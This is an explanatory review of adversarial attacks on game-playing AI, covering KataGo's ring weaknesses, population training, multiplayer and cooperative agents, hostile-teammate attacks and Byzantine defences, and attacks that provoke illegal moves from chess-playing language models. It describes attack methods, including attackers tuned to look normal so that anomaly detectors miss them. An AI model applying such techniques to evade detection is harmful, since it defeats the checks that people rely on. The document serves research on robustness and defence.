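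All nine adversaries used rings but put different things inside them. One built a very large group inside the ring. Others first claimed an area and let KataGo invade it, so that KataGo's stones cut off part of the area and closed the ring. The last one tended to use a small diamond. A person who could beat one of these attacks could almost certainly beat them all, but KataGo did not carry over what it had learned from one to the next.

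A real attacker would not have the adversaries from the earlier rounds, so the team trained a new one, starting from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings. It still discovered rings, and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. Training it took less than 5% of the defence's computation. Typically, the adversary threatens to split the ring at a weak point. KataGo connects the two sides when it could have captured one of several loose stones instead. Connecting fills the ring's last liberty, and KataGo loses the whole ring on the next move.

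At 4,096 visits the fresh adversary won only 4% of its games. Another adversary, which opened by passing several times, won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096. The low win rates at 4,096 visits are encouraging but not conclusive. Neither adversary trained against more than 512 visits, and the original ring attack also made little progress for a long time before it suddenly worked against deep search. The ninth adversary trained up to the same 512-visit limit and still won often at 65,536 visits, so weaknesses remained.

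Finding the attacks took about 18 times as much computation as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues spent 5,114 processor-days on the nine adversaries and 282 on the nine defences. A defender who faces one known attack therefore needs relatively little computation, but protection from attacks that nobody has found yet also requires the computation to search for them.

The training also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the original network beat the defended one in 66% of games. A network with limited training apparently faces a trade-off between resisting attacks and playing ordinary games well, which a perfect player would not face.

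### A different kind of network

The team built the vision transformer mentioned earlier to test whether KataGo's convolutional design caused the problem. They trained it from scratch by self-play for 563 processor-days, and it won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits and, after retraining, in 78% at 65,536 visits.

As the transformer grew stronger, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary. A small convolutional network that the team trained in the same way also lost heavily to the retrained adversary, so the weakness was not unique to transformers. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause. An agent whose only opponent shares its strengths and blind spots may never have a reason to explore the positions that would expose those blind spots.

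### What the defences achieved

The table lists the adversaries' win rates at three levels of search. A dash means the paper's main results include no figure. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary with that used to train its victim.

| Victim | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 network, no defence | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
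| December 2023 network | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| December 2023 network | Retrained ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 network | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Fresh adversary | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Opens by passing | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

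Search now helps KataGo much more than it did. The original attack still won 72% of its games against the undefended network at ten million visits, while the best attack on the May 2024 network won 56% at only 65,536 visits. But KataGo still needs more search to beat the strongest adversaries than to beat a copy of itself at 512 visits.

The later attacks also took more computation. The original ring adversary took 2,223 processor-days, the larger-ring adversary 3,671 and the ninth adversary 7,337. The rise is less clear as a share of the victim's own training, because KataGo had kept training too. (Wang and colleagues put the original attack at 14%, not 10%, because they had a lower estimate of KataGo's training.) These totals include training the older adversaries that each new one started from. Someone who already had those needed only 293 more processor-days to beat the May 2024 network.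 The 467% figure for the transformer is misleading for the same reason, since most of that computation went into training the original adversary.

On human blunders there was no real progress. An amateur could avoid the losing mistakes in all these attacks virtually every time.

Classifiers have gone through a similar cycle. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether certified defences make models secure, recounts that adversarial training stopped attacks that altered an input in a single step, attackers then used several steps, and the next defence was also broken. The Go results are more discouraging in one way, because most of the new attacks were variations on the old one.

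### Practising against many opponents

If self-play fails because the opponent is always a copy, the agent could practise against a more varied group. Marc Lanctot and colleagues proposed a general way to build one in 2017, called policy-space response oracles:

1. Keep a population of strategies and measure how each does against the others.
2. Calculate an equilibrium of the game in which each player picks a strategy from the population.
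3. Train a new strategy to beat the resulting mixture.
4. Add it to the population and repeat, until no new strategy gains anything.

In rock-paper-scissors, a population that starts with rock adds paper. The equilibrium between those two is to always play paper, so the population adds scissors next. With all three present, the equilibrium is to play each equally often, and no strategy can beat that mixture.

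In Go, however, the third step requires a full attack on the current mixture, which takes thousands of processor-days to do thoroughly. If training doesn't find the ring, the population will never include it. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this method, or the one behind the Stratego program DeepNash, might find such strategies and train the program to counter them, but they tested neither method.

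AlphaStar learned in a league of this kind. By 2019 the league contained old versions of the main agents as well as exploiters, agents trained to find their weaknesses. Ananda Kumar (2026), in *ALPHA-KITTEN*, uses one of its rules for choosing opponents. If an agent scores $x$ on average against an opponent, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, that opponent gets the weight

$$w = x(1-x).$$

An even opponent gets a weight of 0.25, one that the agent beats 90% of the time gets 0.09, and one that it beats 99% of the time gets about 0.01. The agent therefore mostly plays close games, from which it learns most, and rarely returns to opponents that it beats easily. The weight is just as small for an opponent that beats the agent 99% of the time, so by this rule alone an agent would seldom face a very successful exploiter. Ananda Kumar's training made 30% of its choices without the weights, so such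 opponents were more likely to be chosen.

Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, a method for two-player games that chooses the environment and the opponent together, because the difficulty of one can depend on the other.

Ananda Kumar's experiment tested how the mix of training opponents affects an agent in two-player Exploding Kittens, a card game with hidden hands and a lot of luck. Each agent trained for 1.25 million games against a pool of fixed opponents and frozen copies of itself. The copies accumulated during training and made up a growing share of the pool. One recipe added a setting that restricted the choice to fixed opponents 40% of the time. By the end of training, agents using this recipe played nearly 60% of their games against fixed opponents, compared with about 30% for the recipe that produced the overall champion.

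Twenty of the best agents then played one another, a random player, a rule-based program and two language models:

| Training recipe | Score against random player | Score against rule-based program | Language models' score against it | Average place among the 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 40% fixed opponents | 93.9% | 97.3% | 7.3% | 17.7 |
| The same without the minimum | 89.7% | 95.4% | 14.8% | 14.0 |
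| The champion's recipe | 89.6% | 93.2% | 11.6% | 5.4 |

The agents with more fixed opponents did best against all four outsiders but finished near the bottom when the agents played each other. Ananda Kumar suggests that agents trained against copies of themselves learn to beat strong players with a similar style, while varied opponents prepare them for unfamiliar play. No experiment tested this explanation, for example by trying several different minimums.

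Two of the outside opponents, the random player and the rule-based program, also belonged to the pool of fixed opponents, so it is unsurprising that more practice against them helped. The language models are therefore a better test. Against them, the three agents with the minimum won between 92.5% and 92.8% of their games and the overall champion won 92.2%, a difference much smaller than the margin of about four points on each figure. An agent can apparently do well in both settings. Chance may explain part of the pattern, because all three agents came from the same training run and each recipe had only one starting seed.

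The experiment is also weak evidence about the worst case, because none of the outsiders had trained to beat these agents. A varied pool may prepare an agent for unfamiliar opponents and still leave a weakness that a determined attacker can find. Kujur found a similar weakness in miniature poker, where an attacker deleted some of the agent's legal options. Training with random deletions reduced the agent's average loss only from 2.45 to 1.82, and training against a lasting set of random deletion patterns did not help.

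### What the proofs cover

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, show that repeated rounds of attack and defence may never settle down, even in simple games. A few methods do come with a proof that they converge. The one by Liu and colleagues, in which the attacker learns much faster than the agent, has a guarantee about the agent's average exploitability over $T$ training steps. For an attacker with full control of the opponent, it amounts to

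$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{exploitability}(\pi_t)\le\delta,$$

where $\delta$ can be as small as the designer likes. If the agent faces its exact worst opponent at every step, $T$ grows with $1/\delta^2$, so halving the remaining exploitability takes four times as many steps. Finding the exact worst opponent every time is usually impractical. The two-speed version instead gives the attacker a step size proportional to $\delta^4$ and the agent one proportional to $\delta^8$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and equal constants, the attacker's steps are 10,000 times larger.

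The proof assumes that the agent stores a table with a separate set of probabilities for every situation, but Go has far too many situations for such a table. The number of steps also depends on how many situations there are. In addition, the proof requires that worst-case play not reach any situation vastly more often than training starts from it. A game that always begins on an empty board breaks this condition, unless training also starts some games from later positions.

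Liu and colleagues could find the exact worst-case opponents in Kuhn poker. In simulated sumo they used neural networks instead of a table, so the proof does not cover their good results there.

PATROL trains several policies for each side, two in most tests, and each policy trains against whichever opposing policy currently does best against it. Guo and colleagues prove that training approaches an equilibrium if the learning rate is bounded and the estimate of future rewards is a smooth function. The remaining error comes from that estimate, and halving the error takes about four times as many games.

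In seven small games with known equilibria, PATROL found the equilibrium every time, while self-play and fictitious play often did not. The larger tests used StarCraft II, a version of Pong and four games between simulated robots. Adversaries generally won less often against PATROL's agents than against self-play agents, although in sumo between four-legged robots the difference could easily have been chance. The adversaries also stopped behaving strangely, which suggests that they had no obvious trick left to learn, though a better attack could still exist.

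The guarantee covers only games in which both players act at the same time, so it does not apply to Go, gomoku or poker. It puts no limit on how long reaching an equilibrium may take, and Liu and colleagues point out that for complicated reward functions even a local equilibrium can be very hard to compute. It also does not ensure any particular win rate. In the game where a runner tries to get past a blocker, PATROL's policy for one side won only 24% of its games against its counterpart. That may be the best that side can do, since a game can favour one side even when both play equilibrium strategies.

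### Recognising a strange position

An agent could also switch to a more cautious policy when it detects an unfamiliar position. In Go, the cautious policy might capture the group inside a ring immediately, even if this gave up a few points elsewhere. That would stop the ring attacks but not the gift attack.

False alarms are one difficulty. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary positions, a program that makes 125 moves per game would play about one of them cautiously for no reason. Unfamiliar positions are also often harmless, as the randomly moving opponents in Gleave and colleagues' experiments showed.

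An attacker can also learn to look normal. Liu and colleagues trained sumo attackers that controlled the opponent only part of the time and otherwise let it follow its usual policy. In their comparison, an attacker with 20% control won as often as an unrestricted one but kept the match much closer to ordinary play. A detector that checked only for odd positions would have had less evidence to use. In the gift attack, too, little looks suspicious for the first hundred moves.

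Another option, which Tseng and colleagues suggest, is to update the program while attackers are still learning to beat it. All their adversaries had the advantage of facing a program that did not change. KataGo's 2024 update shows that a program can unlearn a particular mistake within months. A program that adjusted between games, as people do, would also need protection, because an opponent could lose a few games on purpose to teach it a bad habit.

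## What changes with teammates or more than two players?

The minimax guarantee requires a game with only two players, where whatever one gives up goes to the other. With a third player, those points may go to that player instead, and the guarantee no longer holds. Teammates add a different problem, since an agent may depend on a partner whose behaviour is unlike any it has practised with.

### Three players and no safe strategy

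*Securing Equal Share* (Ge, Wang et al., 2024) illustrates the problem with a voting game that goes back to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Three players each choose 0 or 1. If all three choose the same number, each scores 0. Otherwise, the two in the majority score ½ each and the third loses 1 point.

| Choices of A, B, C | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
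| 0, 0, 1 | ½ | ½ | −1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | ½ | −1 | ½ |
| 0, 1, 1 | −1 | ½ | ½ |

When A and B disagree, C scores ½ either way but decides which of them loses a point. Siding with B instead of A lowers A's score by 1½ and leaves C's unchanged. Suppose the rules made C give B a tenth of a point for siding with B. A player who only wanted points would then side with A, but one with a grudge against A could accept the small loss to inflict the larger one.

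A has no good defence. If A chooses 0 with probability $p$, two opponents who both choose 1 hold it to an average of $-p$, and two who both choose 0 hold it to $-(1-p)$. The most that A can guarantee is therefore

$$\max_p \min\{-p,\,-(1-p)\} = -\tfrac12,$$

which it gets by choosing at random. If A knew the others' strategies in advance, and they chose independently of each other, it could always average at least 0. In a two-player zero-sum game these two numbers would be equal, but here they are half a point apart.

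Playing an equilibrium strategy doesn't help much, because everyone choosing 0 is an equilibrium and so is everyone choosing 1. If a program trained by self-play settles on 0, it will lose a point in every round against two opponents who have settled on 1. More self-play won't fix this, because the training doesn't depend on what those opponents do.

Ge and colleagues set a modest goal for such games, an equal share of the total, which in the voting game is an average of 0. They prove that an agent cannot guarantee even this unless all its opponents use the same strategy and are limited in how they adapt. The agent must also model its opponents. When these conditions hold, their algorithms come close to an equal share after enough games. They argue that online platforms with many players meet the conditions, but two friends colluding against a third player would not. Programs have still beaten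 strong human players at six-player poker, Mahjong and the board game Diplomacy, though little theory explains why.

Poker is a less artificial case. In three-player Kuhn poker, each player gets one card from a deck of a jack, queen, king and ace, and nobody can raise a bet. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) gives an example in which the first player holds the queen, the second the king and the third the ace. The first two check, the third bets, the first folds and the second calls. The third player wins the five-chip pot for a profit of three, while the first loses one chip and the second loses two.

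Even a game as small as simplified three-player Kuhn poker can have equilibria with different payoffs. *Full street simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017) finds some in which one player can move profit between the other two without losing anything. According to *Simplified three player Kuhn poker* (2017), two allies can use this to pass profit to each other when the game is repeated with rotating seats. But the third player also gets a turn in the controlling seat and can then decide how to treat the allies.

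All this makes a defeat harder to interpret. In the voting game, the best possible strategy still loses half a point a round to two opponents who know it and work together. Testers of a multiplayer agent therefore need to check whether another policy would have done better in the same seat.

Shifting alliances are mostly not a problem in team games such as Dota 2, because teammates win or lose together. Ge and colleagues therefore treat such games as similar to two-player ones, but teammates still have to coordinate.

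### An odd partner in the kitchen

Two cooks who meet in a narrow corridor can pass each other if both step to their left or both step to their right. Agents that train together will settle on one of these conventions and may never practise the other. A new partner who follows the other convention is trying to cooperate and has made an equally valid choice, but the two may block each other repeatedly.

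Knott, Carroll and colleagues note in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* (2021) that populations trained by self-play tend to settle on overly specific equilibria in cooperative games. One remedy, other-play, trains an agent to ignore arbitrary differences, such as left versus right, when a game is symmetrical. Another uses records of human play to identify which convention people follow. Both rely on strong assumptions about the partner or the game.

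Knott and colleagues tested partners in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a kitchen. Two players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and serve it. Both get 20 points for each soup.

Training an adversary, as researchers did in Go, makes little sense here. A hostile partner could simply stand at the serving point, and then no agent could score. Trials with human partners were so noisy that they would have needed huge samples. Knott and colleagues turned instead to unit tests, a method from software engineering in which a programmer writes down specific inputs and the right response to each. They built the tests in stages:

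1. They thought of situations that might cause trouble, such as a finished soup left on a counter or a partner who has walked away from the keyboard.
2. They turned each one into a specific starting position in which any person would know what the agent should do, and set a time limit.
3. They varied details such as where the players stood, since a learned agent may react to differences that shouldn't matter.
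4. They watched trained agents, played with them in deliberately odd ways, and added tests for whatever new situations this suggested.

The final set had ten types of test. Five concerned odd states of the kitchen, such as an agent holding the wrong object. Three concerned the partner's behaviour. For example, if the partner blocks the onion dispenser, the agent should take an onion from the counter. The other two were meant to require memory, because the agent has to recognise that its partner is standing still or acting at random and take over the work. An agent's score was the share of tests it passed over 50 runs of each.

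For comparison, Knott and colleagues measured average reward with 20 partners. Ten were networks that imitated recorded human play, and ten were hand-designed planners with a range of human-like habits. They also put models of these two kinds through the tests themselves:

| Model | Odd kitchens | Odd partners | Odd partners, with memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human play | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |
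| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |

The planner earned only 8% more reward than the imitator but passed nearly four times as many of the kitchen tests. An imitator has little to guide it in a kitchen state that the recorded players never reached, whereas a planner can still work out what needs doing.

None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. Almost all the test scores rose when the agents' practice games started from positions in human games, much as KataGo later started some games from ring positions. But average reward stayed about the same for agents trained with imitators and fell for those trained with planners, so anyone who looked only at reward would have dropped the idea.

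Practising with 20 imitators instead of one improved both measures. Practising with 20 planners mostly didn't help and sometimes hurt, perhaps because the planners differed too much for one agent to learn to work with them all. Practising with ten of each gave similar test results to practising with 20 imitators, and more reward. But the extra reward came entirely from one kitchen with a narrow corridor, and half of the partners used to measure it were also planners.

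A planner with no memory, set to be as capable as possible, passed 75% of the memory tests, so passing them doesn't prove that an agent remembers what its partner did. Knott and colleagues also left out situations with more than one reasonable response, such as when both cooks have empty hands and an agent could sensibly fetch either an onion or a dish. Private conventions matter most in those situations, so the tests are better at detecting an agent that can't cope with an absent partner than one whose habits clash with a competent partner's.

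### Searching a football pitch for mistakes

Hand-written tests find only the failures that somebody thinks to look for. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces MADRID, a method that automates the search. The researchers applied it to TiZero, a program for simulated eleven-a-side football that had trained for 45 days on a large computing system. Ten agents with the same network control the outfield players, and the game controls the goalkeepers.

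A test position $\theta$ consists of the coordinates of the 20 outfield players and the ball. Play lasts until a goal or for 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. Let $V^\theta(\pi_A,\pi_B)$ be 1 if team A scores, −1 if team B scores and 0 if neither does, averaged over repeated runs. MADRID then compares TiZero, $\pi_T$, with a reference policy, $\pi_R$, in the same position and against the same opponent:

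$$\text{regret} = V^\theta(\pi_R,\pi_T) - V^\theta(\pi_T,\pi_T).$$

If the reference always scores against TiZero, and TiZero always concedes when it plays that side, the regret is 2. In a hopeless position both concede, so the regret is 0 and the search does not favor the position. True regret would compare TiZero with a perfect player. No such player is available, so Samvelyan and colleagues used as references 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game. Their result therefore estimates a lower bound on true regret.

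The search keeps positions in a grid that divides the pitch into 160 cells by the ball's location, with a separate grid for each of the 51 references.

1. Fill some cells with random positions and record the regret in each.
2. Pick a stored position and its reference.
3. Move the players and the ball by small random amounts.
4. Estimate the regret in the new position from four repetitions.
5. Store the new position in the cell for its ball location if that cell is empty or holds a position with lower regret.
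6. Return to step 2.

Keeping one position per cell produces variety. Otherwise the search might return hundreds of versions of the same blunder in front of one goal.

In random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the references on average. After 5,000 rounds of the search, a nominally weaker reference did better than TiZero in about 90% of the stored positions and scored about 70% of the time. A simpler search, which kept the grid but drew every new position from scratch, did about as well at first but then fell behind.

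TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal without being under pressure. From the same positions, the reference agents kept the ball or counterattacked, and often scored. Samvelyan and colleagues describe 11 kinds of failure. In one, a player ran up and down the pitch for no reason. In another, the whole team ran back to defend while the ball was near the opponent's goal, leaving one attacker alone.

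TiZero's trouble with slow players was probably the most useful weakness for a real opponent, because any opponent can choose to walk. TiZero's players always sprint, and they try to block an attacker rather than take the ball. In one example, an attacker walked past three defenders and scored. Most of the other failures depend on where all the players are standing, and MADRID can place them anywhere, so a real opponent may be unable to create those positions.

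The percentages may also be somewhat too high. The simulation is random, and the search keeps the highest estimate without playing the position again. If both policies scored half the time from a position, the reference would still score in all four runs once in 16 tries, and that lucky result would tend to stay in the grid.

Researchers have made more progress in finding such mistakes than in preventing them. Samvelyan and colleagues left retraining TiZero on its failures to future work. Samvelyan's thesis proves a robustness result for MAESTRO, the training method described earlier, but only for two-player zero-sum games and only if training reaches an equilibrium. The thesis leaves extending the method to more players and to cooperation for future work.

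### When one teammate is hostile

An attacker who takes over one member of a team can always do some damage just by not helping. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, also trained the attacker to mislead its teammates. The attack is named after minority influence in social psychology, where a minority can sometimes sway a majority.

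Their attacker never sees its teammates' observations or network weights, and it can't choose which player to control. While it trains, it has access to the full state of the game, but in the attack itself it sees only what its own player sees. Training has three parts. A network learns to predict what each teammate will do next. A second learning agent, the "oracle", looks for the action by each teammate that would harm the team most in the long run. The attacker then earns

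$$r = r_{\text{attack}} + \lambda I,$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is its reward for harming the team, $I$ measures how far it steers the teammates towards the oracle's actions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of this bonus.

Mutual information, a more obvious measure of influence, is how much the attacker's action reveals about a teammate's. An attacker can increase it without changing what its teammates do, by going along with them. In Li and colleagues' tests, a bonus for mutual information often made the attack weaker than no bonus. They therefore kept only the part of the measure that reflects the attacker's effect on its teammates.

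The attack did better than four earlier ones in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six of the tasks were StarCraft II battles, and in the other six, several agents moved the joints of one simulated body. In a battle of ten against eleven, the attacker split its own side into groups that reached the enemy at different times. The victims also spread their fire over many targets instead of killing one enemy at a time.

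Li and colleagues then tried the attack on ten small real robots that had to gather in one place. Another robot left the group to join the hostile one, whereas under the earlier attacks the hostile robot drove away alone and the rest gathered as usual. In ten runs per method, the new attack scored 5.43 points higher than the best earlier attack on a measure of how far apart the robots were. Every attack took over the same robot, so the difference came from how that robot behaved. However, the results are attackers' rewards and don't show how many more battles a StarCraft team would lose.

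Many of the same researchers also worked on a defence, presented in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023). In computer science, a "Byzantine" component is one that keeps running but may do anything. Earlier defences prepared each agent for hostile teammates without letting it work out who was hostile, which can make a team too cautious. In this method, each agent estimates which teammate is hostile and updates that estimate during the game.

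Suppose an agent starts with a 20% suspicion of a teammate. Loyal teammates walk away from a fight 10% of the time and hostile ones 60% of the time. If the teammate walks away, Bayes' rule raises the suspicion to

$$\frac{0.2\times0.6}{0.2\times0.6+0.8\times0.1}=0.6,$$

and if it does so again, to 0.9. In practice the agents can't do this calculation exactly, because they don't know one another's policies during play. A neural network learns to make the estimate from training games in which the right answer is known. As in Liu and colleagues' method, the attacker learns faster than the defenders.

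Li and colleagues then froze the defended teams and trained new attackers that took control of each team member in turn. They ran this test in a simple matrix game, a food-gathering game and a StarCraft battle of four against three. In all three, the defended teams earned close to the maximum reward under attack, and about as much as a team whose members were told who was hostile. When nobody was hostile, they cooperated about as well as ordinary teams. Averaged over several kinds of attack, including random teammates and noisy observations, they earned about 6% more reward than teams with the other defences in the two simpler games and 25% more in StarCraft.

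In the StarCraft battle, a hostile unit could lure two members of an undefended team away from the fight by walking off. A team trained with hostile partners but without the running estimate could still be fooled. When the hostile unit advanced, two damaged units retreated as if help had arrived, and a weaker ally died. The fully defended team kept its damaged units back, sent a healthy one forward to shield them, and concentrated its fire.

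The tests used small teams with at most one hostile member, and that member stayed the same throughout each game. The attacks did not include minority influence. The theory guarantees an advantage over the more cautious approach only in the long run, once the estimates have converged to the truth, and a hostile teammate may do the most damage before then.

The problem was still open in August 2026, when *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) noted that one compromised teammate can severely degrade leading cooperative policies. Its method learns a defence during use, without ever identifying the hostile member. It judges a team by its "security regret", the gap between the team's worst-case score and the best worst-case score that any policy could achieve. If that best score is 10 and the team would score 4 under the worst attack,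 its security regret is 6. If the team actually faces a milder attack and scores 9, the results show a shortfall of only one point, and the other five stay hidden until a stronger attacker exposes them.

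## How do language models cope with unusual play?

A language model can play a game by choosing every move itself or by writing a program that plays. When it chooses its own moves, it writes them as text, such as "e2e4" for moving a piece from e2 to e4, and the text may not describe a legal move. A conventional chess engine almost never plays an illegal move, because it lists the legal moves and picks one. A program written by a language model can also restrict play to legal moves, but a bug in the program can lose the game.

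### Legal moves that provoke illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether an opponent who makes only legal moves can get a chess-playing model to make an illegal one. Write $s$ for the moves played so far, $W(s)$ for the legal next moves and $m(s)$ for the model's choice. The model is sound if

$$m(s) \in W(s)$$

for every legal sequence $s$ that leaves at least one legal move. One illegal reply disproves soundness, but no number of clean games can prove it.

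Their adversary looks one reply ahead. If $M(b \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the model gives to reply $b$ after the adversary plays $a$, the adversary chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in W(s)} \; \max_{b \notin W(s,a)} M(b \mid s,a).$$

For each of its own legal moves, the adversary finds the model's most probable illegal reply, then plays the move for which that probability is highest. If the probabilities after three possible moves are 2%, 10% and 60%, it plays the third. A model that always gives its most probable reply will then break the rules, because no legal reply can have a probability above 40%.

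Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models on six sets of games. Three sets contained random legal moves. The other three contained 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games in which the chess program Stockfish played White, and 16 million human games from the website Lichess. On each set, they trained two models in the ordinary way, to predict the next piece of text, and two to spread their probability evenly over all legal moves. One model of each pair also had to report where every piece stood.

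The adversary played White from 1,000 openings per model. It won if the model made an illegal move or wrongly declared the game over. For comparison, one opponent moved at random and another always played the legal move that the model rated least likely. The second method comes from Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. These are the success rates against four models trained only to predict the next piece of text:

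| Training games | Random moves | Unlikely moves | Aimed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 95% | 95% | 99.6% |
| 2 million random | 85% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 10 million random | 67% | 52% | 97% |
| 16 million human | 11% | about 7% | about 39% |

The aimed attack succeeded 97% to 100% of the time against all 12 models trained on random games. Random moves succeeded 67% to 98% of the time, and unlikely moves 39% to 99%.

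An ordinary test would have missed most of these failures. The model trained on 10 million random games chose legal moves 99.86% of the time in games it had not seen. Against the aimed attack, the same model made an illegal move in 44.5% of games and wrongly declared the game over in another 50.2%.

### Why surprise alone is a weaker attack

An unlikely move can be easy to answer. If White gives away a queen for nothing, the model may have assigned that move a low probability but may still find the obvious capture. The unlikely-move attack selects White's moves only by how improbable they are, whereas the aimed attack takes the model's next move into account. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that most low-probability moves are more or less random to the model, which would explain why playing them worked about as well as playing at random. Similarly, opponents that were merely unfamiliar seldom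 beat Gleave and colleagues' wrestling robots.

The comparison also depends on how the model picks its reply. In the tests above, it always took the most probable continuation. When Balogh and Jelasity let it draw from the four most probable continuations at each step, an opponent playing unlikely moves beat the model trained on 10 million random games 94% of the time, up from 52%. The rate for an opponent playing random moves rose only from 67% to 70%. Unlikely moves therefore seem to make illegal replies more probable, but often not probable enough for one to be the model's first choice.

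The aimed attack needs the probabilities the model assigns to its own replies, which is a form of grey-box access. It also takes more computing time, about 29 seconds a game on one graphics processor against the model trained on 10 million random games, compared with 1.5 seconds for playing unlikely moves.

### What the training games changed

More training games made the models harder to break. Real games also seemed to help a lot, since random moves beat the Lichess model in only 11% of games and the Stockfish model in 15%. But random moves beat the model trained on the smaller set of 500,000 high-quality games 82% of the time.

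A variant of the aimed attack adds up the probabilities of all illegal replies instead of using only the largest. It succeeded in 48% of games against the Lichess model, 64% against the Stockfish model and every game against the model trained on 500,000 high-quality games.

The Lichess model's low failure rate was partly due to familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the test from positions reached by random legal moves:

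| Start of the game | Random moves | Unlikely moves | Aimed moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar opening | 11% | about 7% | about 39% |
| 20 random moves | 24% | 17% | 67% |
| 40 random moves | 36% | 27% | 79% |
| 60 random moves | 50% | 37% | 86% |

They argue that a model trained on good games plays good moves, which keep the game close to positions it has seen. The random openings had already taken the game away from those positions. A real opponent would have to steer the game into unfamiliar positions against a model trying to win, so the higher figures overstate what one player could achieve from the normal starting position.

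Training the Lichess model to spread its probability over all legal moves seemed to make it much worse, and it lost 91% of its games against a player that moved at random. But those games lasted 132 moves on average, counting each player's moves separately, compared with 50 for the ordinary Lichess model. The ordinary model probably checkmated the random player before having many chances to make a mistake, while the other model had to keep making legal moves for much longer.

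Many models also became extremely unreliable after 150 moves, and no training game had lasted longer than that. An opponent could therefore sometimes win by prolonging the game, without making any strange moves. A per-game success rate combines these failures with mistakes in short games, so it should be reported alongside game lengths.

Teaching a model to report the board did not help either. After training on 10 million random games with this extra task, its reports were almost perfect, but the aimed attack still succeeded 98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity found that the part of the network that reports the board and the part that chooses the move were largely independent, so the choice of move depended little on the accurate board information.

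All 24 were small research models with 86 million parameters each (the adjustable numbers in a network), trained only on lists of chess moves. A second set of 24 models with a newer design had the same weaknesses. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers* gives a more favourable result. Its 270-million-parameter chess model consistently made legal moves on kinds of board it had never seen, though its strategy was weaker there. Both findings can be true, because a model may handle a wide range of unfamiliar boards and still fail on one that an adversary has chosen to provoke a mistake.

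### Large models against a strong opponent

General-purpose language models are far larger, and most have trained on much more than chess. In *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026) tested 12 of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their benchmark, XiangqiBench, has 119 endgames in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, in which the model can force checkmate and a strong xiangqi program defends.

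Each model tried every endgame three times under two conditions. In one, it received the current board and a list of legal moves every turn, and could try out sequences of moves on a copy of the board. In the other, it saw the board only at the start and had no such tool. A model forfeited if it kept making illegal moves or failed to issue a command. The table shows six of the models:

| Model | Won, board shown | Forfeited, board shown | Forfeited, board hidden |
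|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1% | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 6.2% | 25.5% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.3% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.8% | 0.0% | 13.2% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.8% | 1.1% | 93.8% |

Across all 12, the average forfeit rate rose from 2.7% with the board shown to 27.6% with it hidden. The instructions for the hidden-board condition wrongly described the standard opening position, although the game started from an endgame, so the increase may not mean that models lose track of the pieces. Of the illegal moves that models tried on their first turn, 70.5% would have been legal only from the standard opening.

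Chai and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini corrected instructions on endgames that each had won before. GPT-5.5 won 38.1% of its attempts without board updates or tools, compared with 39.7% with both. With the faulty instructions, it had won 9.5% of attempts at the same endgames. Gemini won 41.7% without updates or tools and 48.3% with them. The two strongest models could therefore follow these short endgames quite well from a list of moves. Chai and colleagues did not run this check on the other ten models, so those models' forfeit rates with the board hidden remain hard to interpret.

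Qwen forfeited most often when it was given a list of legal moves, so losing track of the board can't explain the forfeits. Trouble with the required command format might explain them.

### Planning against an imagined opponent

To test a sequence of moves in XiangqiBench, a model had to supply the opponent's replies as well as its own moves. In 1,677 cases, a model tested a legal sequence and then played the first move of that sequence in the game. The defender's actual reply differed from the one the model had supplied in 49.3% of these cases. Some of the supplied replies may have been equally good, so this is not a rate of bad predictions. But when the replies differed, the rest of the tested sequence no longer applied.

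The tool still helped. When Chai and colleagues removed it, GPT-5.5's win rate on endgames it had won before fell from 39.7% to 25.4%. Gemini's fell from 48.3% to 33.3%, but that drop could be chance because there were so few endgames. Checking a plan against one possible reply seems better than not checking it.

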